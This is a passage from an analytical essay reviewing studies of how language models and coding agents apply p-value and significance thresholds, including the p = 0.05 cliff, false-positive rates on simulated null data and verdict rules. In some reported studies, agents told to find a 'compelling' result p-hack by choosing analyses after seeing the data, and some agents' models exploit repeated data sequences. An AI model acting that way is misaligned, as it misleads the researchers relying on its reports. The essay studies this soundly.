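- **Prediction.** In a trial, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. Is a new patient more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on Drug A, or is it impossible to tell?
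- **Decision.** After the same trial, should physicians prescribe Drug A or Drug B, or is there no difference between them?

In one version of the description question, every answer began with the words "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". The other version left these words out.

McShane and colleagues changed only the p-value, using ten values between 0.01 and 0.27, including pairs just either side of 0.05 and 0.10. They asked each model each version 100 times. In the drug trial the recovery rates stayed the same, so a different p-value implies a different number of patients. If the two groups were equal in size, a p-value of 0.049 implies about 302 patients in each, and 0.051 implies about 297.

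The table shows how many times out of 100 each model chose the first group or Drug A at p = 0.049 and at p = 0.051.

| Model | Description, with preamble | Description, without preamble | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 → 100 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 31 | 100 → 99 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
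| ChatGPT 4 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 1 | 100 → 100 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | 100 → 98 | 98 → 97 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 75 → 23 | 71 → 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 → 41 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 0 | 80 → 0 |
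| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 96 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 18 |

The sharp drop is clearest on the prediction question, where a difference of five patients per group made nine of the twelve original models choose Drug A less than half as often. ChatGPT 4o Mini and Claude 3 Sonnet did not drop sharply at p = 0.051, but had fallen to 18 and 1, respectively, by p = 0.099. Only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model, still chose Drug A every time at p = 0.101.

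On the decision question, half of the twelve models barely changed their answers when p crossed 0.05. Some had a cutoff at a higher p-value. ChatGPT 4o recommended Drug A 92 times at p = 0.099 and only 36 times at p = 0.101, so it seems to have used 0.05 for predicting and 0.10 for prescribing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended Drug A 99 times at p = 0.051 and never at p = 0.099. Human researchers had also been more willing to choose Drug A at p-values above 0.05 when asked for a decision instead of a prediction.

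These two questions are not strictly comparable, however, because the prediction question let a model answer "impossible to tell", while the decision question required it to recommend a drug or say that the drugs were the same.

Most models answered the description question correctly on both sides of 0.05. Errors were more common at higher p-values. In the version without the preamble, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the longer-lived group 100 times at p = 0.051 but only 8 times at p = 0.101. Some models said that 8.2 and 7.5 months were no different. Claude 3 Sonnet did so in 1,566 of its 3,000 answers to the same version, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 770.

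Some answers followed no cutoff. When the description question included the preamble, Claude 3 Opus became more accurate as the evidence weakened, from 41 correct at p = 0.051 to 72 at p = 0.101. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 100 at 0.051, 59 at 0.099 and 100 at 0.101.

### Whether the cliff is a mistake

McShane and colleagues count Drug A as the correct prediction at every p-value, for a Bayesian reason. Someone who knows nothing about the drugs, and so starts by treating every size of difference as equally plausible, should give Drug A a probability of 1 − p/2 of being better. That is 97.55% at p = 0.049, 97.45% at p = 0.051, and still 87% at p = 0.26. The question includes a statement that there are no earlier studies, which encourages this starting point.

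A different prior gives a different answer. Suppose that the drugs differ in only one comparison in ten. A result with p = 0.049 is at most about seven times as probable if the drugs differ, by whatever amount, as if they don't. The chance that they differ is then at most 44%, so "impossible to tell" is a reasonable answer. At p = 0.051, the chance is at most 43%.

So "Drug A" and "impossible to tell" are both defensible, depending on the prior. The prior can't easily explain, though, why nine models switch from one to the other in this narrow gap. A model that weighed the evidence gradually would have to switch somewhere, since it must pick one option, but it would be an odd coincidence for so many to switch at 0.05.

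Following the 0.05 convention isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that answers "impossible to tell" at p = 0.051 is suspending judgement, as Levi recommended, and Wilholt would add that readers expect a 0.05 threshold in medicine. But some models went further and concluded that the treatments were equal, which is a mistake.

Calling an answer wrong seems easier to justify for the description question, because 8.2 is greater than 7.5 at any p-value. But *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* challenges even this judgment. The question describes an experiment with random assignment, so readers may think it asks whether the writing exercise caused the difference, and a p-value is relevant to that even for the patients in the study alone. The objection explains why a careful researcher might hesitate, but the answer option is only about which average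 was greater, not why. McShane and Gal also asked their participants what statistical model they had in mind, and only a few mentioned one based on random assignment.

At p = 0.051, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly every time with the preamble and incorrectly every time without it. It could evidently compare the two averages, so it probably took the question without the preamble to be about patients in general. The preamble made little difference to human researchers, who made the mistake either way.

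Readers have disputed the decision question too. When the statistician Andrew Gelman posted about *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* on his blog, one reader objected that nobody should choose a drug without knowing its side effects and price. Others replied that the survey had asked which drug would "maximize your chance of recovery", and the reader conceded the point. The objection has more force against the question for language models, which asks only what physicians should prescribe and doesn't mention recovery, although side effects are equally unknown at p-values of 0.049 and 0.051.

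### Warning the models about thresholds

McShane and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the questions. One version quoted all six principles from the ASA's 2016 statement, and another quoted only the principle that warns against deciding by a threshold alone. On the prediction question, neither text raised any of the twelve models' scores at p = 0.051, though the researchers had expected the warnings to help, and several scores fell sharply. With all six principles, ChatGPT 4o Mini fell from 99 to 10, and Claude 3 Haiku, which had shown no cliff without a warning, fell from 100 to 0.

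McShane and colleagues suspect that text about p-values, even critical text, leads models to give p-values more weight. One of the six principles says that a p-value alone is not a good measure of evidence, which could also lead a cautious reader to answer "impossible to tell", but that reader should give the same answer at every p-value. Most models still chose Drug A nearly every time at p = 0.01, so the warning seems to have made them stricter without making them less dependent on a cutoff. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which never chose Drug A, even at p = 0.01, when it saw the single principle. Its answers no longer changed sharply at a cutoff, but only because the model no longer distinguished strong evidence from weak.

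The warning did help o3-mini. The single principle raised its score on the prediction question from 0 to 37 at p = 0.051. On the description question without the preamble, it raised the score at p = 0.099 from 16 to 87. Scores on the decision question hardly changed. The study included only one reasoning model, so its results can't show whether reasoning models in general make better use of such advice.

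### Where the cutoff comes from

In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), an article from his business school, McShane says models make this mistake because they are trained on the writing of people, who make it all the time. He speculates that newer models may do worse because they imitate people more closely. The article overstates how general the problem is. It describes models as much less likely to answer the description question correctly at p = 0.051, but with the preamble and no added warning, eleven of the twelve models were right at least 98 times in 100.

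Some of the evidence fits McShane's explanation. Neither 0.05 nor 0.10 has special mathematical status, so a model that changes its answer there has almost certainly picked up a human convention. Published p-values also cluster just below 0.05, which gives a model many examples of claims on that side of the threshold. When McShane and colleagues asked for reasons, the models' explanations tended to refer to significance and particular thresholds. For example, ChatGPT 4o's explanation for its answer at p = 0.049 was that the result was significant at the conventional 5% level.

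McShane and colleagues also ran a few trials without any p-value, and the models still brought up significance. ChatGPT 4o wrote that the drug study didn't report whether the difference was statistically significant. The researchers read this as a sign that the habit is deeply ingrained, but the remark is fair, because a reader can't tell whether 52% against 44% is more than noise without a p-value or the number of patients. It would be more worrying if models raised significance where it was irrelevant, such as when comparing the two averages.

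The experiment can show that a cutoff exists, but not whether the model got it from pretraining or from human ratings. Differences within one family of models suggest that pretraining text isn't the only cause. Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku came out together and probably learned from similar text, yet at p = 0.051 they chose Drug A on the prediction question 0, 93 and 100 times, respectively. Their different sizes or later training may explain this.

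A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the questions to the same model before and after it is trained on human ratings. If the cliff appears only afterwards, the raters are more likely to be the source. A more direct test would be to train small models on papers edited to change the usual cutoff from 0.05 to, say, 0.03. If models learn the cliff from the text, it should move to 0.03.

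The results also come from old models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released several newer generations, and a cliff in ChatGPT 4 or Claude 3 Opus is weak evidence of how large it is in their successors. McShane and colleagues doubted that larger models or more human feedback would fix the problem, because the human interpretations that models learn from are themselves prone to error. The o3-mini result gives this view some support, since time to reason didn't remove the cliff. Running the questions again on current models would be easy, but they would need new stories and numbers. McShane and colleagues published their questions and the intended answers in April 2025, so a newer model may have learned the answers without changing how it reads other p-values.

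### Choosing genes with a stated cutoff

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested more recent models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) on a related task, in which the prompt states the cutoff and the model has to apply it. Each model received a table from a standard program that compares how active genes are in lung tumours and in the lymph nodes that drain them. The table listed an adjusted p-value for each gene, which controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the genes declared significant. The models could not run code, and each prompt ran ten times.

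The prompt asked for genes with an FDR of 0.05 or lower. No gene in the table met that cutoff, so the right answer was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 matched the program's answer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero, which suggests that it listed genes anyway.

Riasat then asked for the genes with an FDR between 0.05 and 0.10, of which there were 35. She scored the answers with the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient. The Jaccard index is the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap coefficient is the number of shared genes divided by the length of the shorter list, so it is 1 whenever one list contains the other.

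| Model | Jaccard index, FDR 0.05 or lower | Jaccard index, FDR 0.05 to 0.10 | Overlap coefficient, FDR 0.05 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two scores together suggest that GPT-5.2 returned about 46 genes, 26 of them correct, and that Gemini returned about 125, including all 35 correct ones. The table had 127 genes with an FDR between 0.05 and 0.15, so Gemini probably returned nearly all of them and ignored the upper limit of 0.10.

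Riasat concludes that relaxed thresholds encourage models to select too many genes. Two of the models' scores fit this conclusion, but the comparison is uneven because returning nothing under the strict cutoff is much easier than selecting exactly 35 genes under the looser one. Errors in reading a long table could produce the same pattern even if the models treated weak evidence the same way under both cutoffs. An agent that could run code would avoid those errors by filtering the table in one line.

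Another prompt asked for the 20 genes most likely to be true positives among the 127, using both effect size and adjusted p-value. Riasat's answer key ranked the genes by adjusted p-value alone. Gemini matched all 20 and GPT-5.2 matched 5. Riasat counts Gemini's answer as a success and GPT-5.2's as a failure, but GPT-5.2 may have given weight to effect size, as the prompt asked. Because Gemini matched the key exactly, effect size probably made no difference to its choice, which is closer to the habit McShane and Gal found in researchers.

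Gemini could ignore the p-value when instructed to. After the prompt was changed to have the models rank mainly by effect size, only 3 of the 20 genes on Gemini's list stayed the same, compared with 17 for GPT-5.2 and all 20 for Claude. Gemini's list should have changed because the two prompts give different instructions, though Riasat treats the change as sensitivity to minor wording.

The models gave nearly identical answers, including wrong ones, on all ten runs, so getting the same answer to a repeated prompt is no evidence that a model has applied the cutoff correctly. The consistency is unsurprising because Riasat set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. In a further ranking task, Claude consistently returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

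### Changing only the field

McShane and colleagues used medical examples throughout, and Riasat used one cancer dataset, so their results can't show whether a model always uses 0.05 or follows each field's convention. A test that changes only the field could show this, and also whether the model considers the consequences of errors.

The prompt could describe a study that measured one quantity and found it some number of standard errors above the value expected if there were no effect, then ask whether the study supports the hypothesis. Versions of the prompt would place the study in psychology, economics, toxicology, genetics or particle physics and otherwise be identical. The researcher would raise the result in small steps from 1 to 7 standard errors, ask each version 100 times at each step, and record where the model starts to answer "supported" more than half the time.

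The prompt would also have to fix the quantities that make up K, the prior odds multiplied by the error-cost ratio. Otherwise a model could reasonably demand more from a physicist because new particles are rare. Suppose it says that the effect is as likely to exist as not, that a real effect would average 2.8 standard errors, and that the researchers planned only this one test. The three kinds of model should then switch at different points:

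| Field named in the prompt | One cutoff everywhere | The field's own cutoff | Cutoff from costs, both errors equally bad | Cutoff from costs, false positive ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (one star) | 1.96 | 1.64 | 1.40 | 2.22 |
| Psychology | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.40 | 2.22 |
| Toxicology (common tumour, trend test) | 1.96 | 2.58 | 1.40 | 2.22 |
| Particle physics (discovery) | 1.96 | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.22 |
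| Genetics (genome-wide study) | 1.96 | 5.45 | 1.40 | 2.22 |

Particle physics and genetics are the most useful fields here, because their cutoffs are so far from the others that a noisy model couldn't reach them by accident. The cutoffs in economics and psychology differ by only a third of a standard error, which would take many more trials to detect.

The researcher should run a second set of prompts that leaves out the number of tests. Geneticists use a cutoff of 5.45 because they test about a million positions, and that reason doesn't apply to a study that planned a single test. A model that accounts for this should use a lower cutoff when the prompt mentions one test than when it gives no number, whereas a model that has only memorised the cutoff would use 5.45 both times. The same check works for the stricter tumour cutoff, which also allows for repeated testing.

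The word "supported" also affects how to interpret the answers. Physicists call a three-sigma result "evidence" and reserve "discovery" for five sigma, so a model that starts calling physics results supported at three sigma may be following the field's convention correctly. Asking separately whether the result counts as evidence and whether it counts as a discovery would settle this. It would also show whether the model distinguishes the two words in fields that have no such convention.

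## Agents tested on data where the truth is known

The questionnaires gave each model a finished p-value. An agent that analyses a dataset must produce its own p-values, decide which to trust and give a verdict, and each step can make it more or less strict. Researchers can measure its overall strictness by testing it on simulated data. If they generate 100 datasets with no effect and the agent reports an effect in 30 of them, its false-positive rate is 30%, even if it says it uses a 5% threshold.

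That rate is the agent's implicit threshold for the whole analysis, which can be much looser than the cutoff it applies to each test. An agent that tests eight unrelated, useless predictors at 0.05 and reports the best one will claim an effect in about 34% of datasets (1 − 0.95⁸). For this reason, Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a negative control, a case where the effect cannot exist, must go through the whole analysis, including the choice of which result to report. Researchers also need datasets with a real effect, because an agent that never reports an effect has a false-positive rate of zero.

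### Forecasting returns that contain no signal

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, applied this method to a finance task. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight candidate predictors. It had to build a model that forecast returns better than the historical average, or conclude that it could not. The instructions did not specify how much evidence a positive verdict needed. Liu removed the predictors' names and rescaled their values so the agents could not recognise them, and allowed each agent 40 calls for running code and logging the models it tried.

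Of the 350 simulated samples, 110 contained no signal. In the other 240, one of the eight predictors explained between 0.25% and 1% of the variation in monthly returns. Over 700 months, the strongest signal, 1%, puts the predictor's estimated effect about 2.7 standard errors from zero on average. A single test planned in advance would detect an effect of that size about three times in four.

Liu compared the agents with a conventional procedure that tests the eight predictors and the average return over the past year, then applies Holm's correction for nine tests. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on, which makes it slightly more lenient than the Bonferroni correction. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra from OpenAI, and on Qwen3-32B, an older model that anyone can download.

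| | False positives (110 samples without a signal) | Detections (80 samples with the 1% signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Corrected regression test | 8% | 56% |

The test's rate of 8% is above its nominal 5%, but chance could easily explain that difference in 110 samples. The agents' rates were all significantly higher than the test's.

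The agents may still have been using 0.05 for each test. Liu checked 80 of the no-signal samples and found that 51% had at least one supplied predictor with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. An agent that reported every such predictor would have been wrong in about half of those samples. The four agents' false-positive rates in the same samples ranged from 16% to 42%, which is lower than that but much higher than if they had corrected for multiple testing.

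### Comparing agents with an equally lenient test

Opus and Terra detected more real signals than the regression test, but any procedure can detect more by accepting weaker evidence. To check whether the agents were better at telling signals from noise, Liu loosened the test until its false-positive rate equalled each agent's, then compared detection rates.

For Opus, this meant a test with a 36% false positive rate, the agent's rate in the 80 samples Liu used for matching. Liu set the looser level in two ways. When it was set using 8,000 newly simulated samples without a signal, the test detected about 84% of the 1% signals, compared with 74% for Opus. When it was set using the samples that the agents had analysed, the test detected about 68%. The results differ because the agents' samples happened to contain unusually many misleading predictors (the 51% above, compared with 39% in the large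 simulation).

The differences for Sol and Terra were also small enough to be chance under both methods. Qwen's detection rate was below that of an equally lenient test, by 42 percentage points with the first method and 26 with the second. Its positive verdicts were almost uninformative. In matched sets of 80 samples, it reported success in 40% of those without a signal and 44% of those with the strongest one.

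The agents have little room to outperform the test, because the only real signals are simple linear ones, which the test is designed to detect. But when a signal existed, Liu counted any positive verdict as a detection, even if the agent had picked the wrong predictor. This probably inflates the detection rates of the most lenient agents.

Relying on the agents would also have made forecasts less accurate. Suppose a forecaster uses an agent's model whenever the verdict is positive and the historical average otherwise. With the 1% signal, this strategy explained 0.16% to 0.17% of the variation in later returns for the three commercial agents, compared with 0.23% for the same strategy based on the regression test. With no signal, following any of the four agents gave worse forecasts than always using the historical average.

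### Adding one sentence about a 5% level

Liu then added an instruction telling the three commercial agents to predict success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every specification they had tried. The instruction did not say which test to use. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without it, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime, so their baseline figures differ slightly from those above.

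| | False positives, no threshold stated | False positives, 5% sentence | Detections, no threshold stated | Detections, 5% sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

In the samples without a signal, 100 verdicts changed from positive to negative with the sentence, and none changed from negative to positive. So the agents can be much stricter than they are by default, and their leniency in the first experiment didn't come from an inability to apply a threshold.

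The agents did not all end up with a false-positive rate of 5%, though. Opus came close: its remaining false positives were compatible with a true rate of up to 8%, and it detected 45% of the signals, compared with about 39% for an equally strict regression test. Sol and Terra were too strict. Sol detected 6% of the signals and Terra 15%, while a regression test with a false-positive rate of only 1% would have detected about 25%. They may have corrected for every model they had tried as if each were a separate hypothesis, although many of those models were probably variations on the same eight predictors. A researcher who asks for 5% can therefore get a much stricter test and miss most of the real effects. One alternative is to have a fixed external test decide instead of the agent, as *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) does.

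### Prior research and repeated runs

A different sentence shifted the agents' conclusions in both directions. Across 160 samples, some with a signal and some without, Liu either told each agent that prior research pointed to a real signal, told it that forecasting was very unlikely to work, or said nothing about prior research.

| | "Very unlikely to work" | Nothing | "Genuine signal" |
|---|---|---|---|
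| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The table gives the share of positive verdicts. The samples were flawed because Liu built them by resampling shocks from real returns, which repeated some sequences, and some of Terra's models exploited the repetition. The number that did so varied with the instruction. Even when Liu counted all those runs against the pattern, the optimistic sentence raised Terra's rate of positive verdicts by 42 percentage points over the pessimistic one.

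An agent that believes the optimistic sentence in its prompt gains background knowledge and should shift its verdict toward a signal, so this isn't the instability described in the first section. But if someone who already believes in a signal tells the agent so and then treats its positive verdict as new evidence, they count their own belief twice. The optimistic sentence also raised the rate of positive verdicts in samples with no signal, so the person who writes the prompt partly determines the false-positive rate.

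Liu tested for instability by running each agent three times, with identical data and instructions, on 40 samples, half of them without a signal. In the samples without a signal, all three verdicts agreed 80% of the time for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra. With a signal, the figures were 85%, 70% and 70%. Qwen's three verdicts agreed in 45% of the samples without a signal and only 15% of those with one, while three coin tosses agree 25% of the time. The commercial agents therefore had something like a blurred cutoff. If a result lies near it, a single run can give either verdict, and a user who reruns the agent until it reports a signal will get more false positives than Liu measured.

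### A "more likely than not" rule

Each agent also had to state the probability that its model would beat the historical average in the following 360 months. In all 3,990 runs of the three commercial agents without the 5% sentence, the agent gave a positive verdict exactly when the probability it stated was at least 0.5.

This looks very different from a 5% significance rule. Someone who reports an effect whenever it is more likely than not treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. In the formula from the section on weighing errors, that means K is 1 when a signal is as likely as not. The agents' error rates roughly fit this. If we treat each verdict as a single test of a bell-shaped statistic, Opus's rates would be the best choice for a K of about 0.9, Sol's for 1.6 and Terra's for 0.6. With the 5% sentence, Opus's K rises to about 4.8, which is also the K that the conventional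 threshold implies for a trial with 80% power. These figures are crude because the agents ran many tests, not one.

Liu asked whether the model *will* outperform, and people ordinarily say something will happen when they think it more likely than not. A question about whether the data establish a predictive relationship might have produced a stricter rule, so the result doesn't establish that the models treat the two errors as equally bad in general.

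The agents may also have chosen their probabilities to fit their verdicts, rather than the reverse. The 5% sentence changed what they should report, but not how likely a given model was to beat the average, so if the probabilities had been independent estimates, many runs should have combined a probability above 0.5 with a negative verdict. Opus gave more than 50 fewer positive verdicts with the sentence, yet the old link between verdict and probability held in 189 of its 190 runs. It seems to have lowered its probabilities to match its stricter verdicts.

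The agents' probabilities were also too high when they gave positive verdicts. Opus put the chance of success at 59% on average, but its model succeeded 41% of the time. The figures were 69% and 48% for Sol, 66% and 35% for Terra, and 54% and 8% for Qwen. A user who followed Jeffrey's advice to ignore the verdict and weigh the errors using the probability would start from a number that was too high. Liu also found that once the verdict was known, the probability did little to help predict which models would succeed.

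### Asking for a compelling finding

Liu's instructions allowed the agent to report no finding. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave their agent more reason to report one. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They told the agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression.

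Opus 5.5 reported a result with p at or below 0.05 in 54% of the simulated datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88%, and GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, in 97 of 99. Luna also reported one in 97% of 102 datasets that the researchers made from three real economics studies by shuffling the treatment or inventing one, so that it could have no effect.

When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on new datasets without an effect, the analyses gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time, as they should. The tests themselves were therefore sound, and the false positives came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this didn't solve the problem, because they also used the data to decide which analyses to count in the correction.

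When the programme did raise employment, by 6.2 percentage points, Luna reported a significant result in every dataset. The same analyses reached significance 68% of the time on new data. In 12 of the 99 datasets, Luna had picked an outcome that the programme didn't affect.

These rates measure how often the agent presented a significant result when asked for one, which is weaker than claiming that the programme works. The prompt also told the agent to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so a careful reader would have some warning. Sol was the strictest agent in Liu's task, where Opus gave about twice as many false positives, but in the employment trial Sol was much more lenient than Opus. The tasks differ in many ways, and OpenAI may have updated Sol between them, but this reversal is hard to reconcile with each model having a fixed threshold of its own.

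### Datasets with shuffled columns

Simulated data can be unrealistically tidy. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) instead started with 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffled every column separately. In a table of football players, for example, each player's skin tone would end up beside someone else's red cards. Each column keeps its values, but any remaining relationship between columns is due to chance, so the right answer to nearly any question about such a relationship is "no".

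GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, received each shuffled dataset 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Its average score was between 7 and 32 for every dataset, so it usually gave the right answer, which was no. For five of the datasets, the averages and spreads imply that at most about 4 in 100 answers were above 50. The scores varied much more for two others, a survey about extramarital affairs and an experiment on how children learn from one another. If those scores followed a bell curve, roughly one answer in six would have been a yes.

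This is a better record than Liu's agents had, and the prompt probably explains some of the difference. Rewolinski and colleagues told the agent to take statistical significance into account and to answer no when evidence of a relationship was lacking. They did not name a cutoff, but the instruction comes close to Liu's 5% sentence. The instruction may also have made the agent harder to lead. Some prompts began by strongly stating that the answer was yes, and others that it was no. On the original, unshuffled data, these and other changes to the prompt or column names explained only about 2.5% of the variation in scores.

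When they read the explanations for the yes answers on shuffled data, Rewolinski and colleagues found two main causes.

- **Misreading p-values.** One question was whether having children makes people less likely to have affairs. In a shuffled version, the agent found affairs among 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with them, with a p-value of 0.78. A regression gave 0.87. The agent nevertheless scored the answer 80 and wrote that the data provided evidence for the claim.
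- **Relying on the most favourable test.** For the children's learning experiment, the agent asked whether copying behaviour varied with age and between eight sites. Age made no significant difference in either of its two models, and neither did site in the first. In the second, a few sites differed, with a smallest p-value of about 0.006, and the agent answered 70. The two models together contain 16 such coefficients, and a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests requires a p-value below 0.003.

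The second cause is a loose threshold of the kind Liu and Gunsilius and colleagues measured. The first is unrelated to the threshold, because no cutoff in use would count a p-value of 0.87 as support. A false-positive rate includes errors from both causes, so researchers have to read the explanations to know whether a stricter instruction would help.

Having another agent check the work does not help much. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 slightly different reruns would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, its estimates correlated only weakly with what the other runs had found (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement).

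They also tried data with a weak relationship that explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. This was enough to push the average answer above 50 for the football data and a set of mortgage applications. The agent was right to answer yes, but in a large dataset that answer is little evidence that the effect matters.

### What the agent already knows

Liu removed the predictors' names, which leaves little for a model to recall. Real data have names, and a model may have learned the published answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested for this problem with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, Zhang and Li edited the data file so that the evidence for the right answer either disappeared or pointed to a different option.

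Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. With the evidence removed, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene that was the correct answer from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it because it was "the only option left". When the evidence supported a different option, the agents chose that option in 61% of runs.

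Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, though the multiple-choice format did push the agent to pick something, and a biologist might also distrust data that contradict a textbook. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. An agent's false-positive rate on anonymous series may therefore be a poor guide to how much evidence it needs on a familiar question, where it may hardly use the data.

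### One task, one tool budget

The 16% to 44% figure comes from one kind of task, in which Liu's agents all looked for weak predictors of returns with the same budget of 40 calls. A larger budget might have led them to try more models and find more false signals. Rewolinski and colleagues covered several subjects, but mostly with one agent and one way of removing the signal.

None of the experiments changed the field while keeping the numbers the same, or told the agent the consequences of each error. In finance, Harvey and colleagues proposed a t-statistic threshold of 3, at which nine independent tests would produce at least one false positive only about 2% of the time. Liu's agents were far more lenient, so they were evidently not applying that threshold.

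Liu's samples would suit the experiment proposed at the end of the previous section. The predictors have no names, so a researcher could present the same 110 samples as market returns, physics detector readings or monitoring data on a drug's side effects, and could state the consequences of a wrong verdict in some versions.

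## Agents compared with human teams on real data

Nobody knows the right answer for most real datasets, so researchers can't count an agent's false positives there as they can in simulations. They can still measure how much a conclusion depends on who does the analysis. In a many-analysts study, organisers give many teams the same dataset and hypothesis, and each team decides independently how to test it. Since the data are identical, any disagreement comes from the teams' choices.

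*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known example in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Such disagreement is common. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine each claim. Of the 504 new analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

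Most of an analyst's choices, such as whom to exclude or what to control for, affect the estimates. A verdict rule then turns those estimates into "supported" or "not supported". A team that has fitted 20 models might require most of them to be significant, or rely only on the one it planned as its main test. Summarizing many analysts' verdicts also requires a rule. Of the 100 claims Aczel and colleagues studied, 34 count as robust if every analyst has to agree, but 80 do if a majority is enough.

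Human researchers do not apply very consistent rules when they draw conclusions from their results. In a 2022 study led by Nate Breznau, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

### Different rules built on the same 0.05

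In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent completed 20 separate runs without human help. In each run it wrote a plan, analysed the data and wrote a conclusion.

Claude Code stated an explicit verdict rule in 11 of its 20 plans (12 according to another passage of the paper), and Codex in none. Some rules required a negative estimate with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, which is equivalent to a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Six of Claude Code's runs used counting rules, such as requiring a negative coefficient at p < 0.05 for at least four of six survey outcomes. One Codex run counted the hypothesis as supported if either the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving had a significant negative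 effect.

These rules all use a threshold of 0.05, but some are much stricter than others. The table below assumes that the tests are independent, that only significant negative coefficients count, and that each test has 50% power if the hypothesis is true.

| Verdict rule | Chance of "supported" if there is no effect | Chance of "supported" if the effect is real |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, chosen in advance | 2.5% | 50% |
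| Either of two coefficients | 4.9% | 75% |
| At least four of six coefficients | 0.0006% | 34% |
| Any one of twelve coefficients | 26% | over 99% |

If the tests were independent, the rule requiring four of six would be about as strict as a 4.4 sigma threshold, while the rule accepting any of twelve would be very easy to pass by chance. In practice the tests are related, because the same people answered all the survey questions, so the rules differ less in strictness. If the tests always agreed, all four rules would have a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that an analyst used "p < 0.05" unless they also know the verdict rule.

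Without any pressure, the agents' verdicts resembled those of the human teams. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were not significant, so many different rules would have led to "not supported", which makes the agreement less impressive.

### Telling the agents to favour the hypothesis

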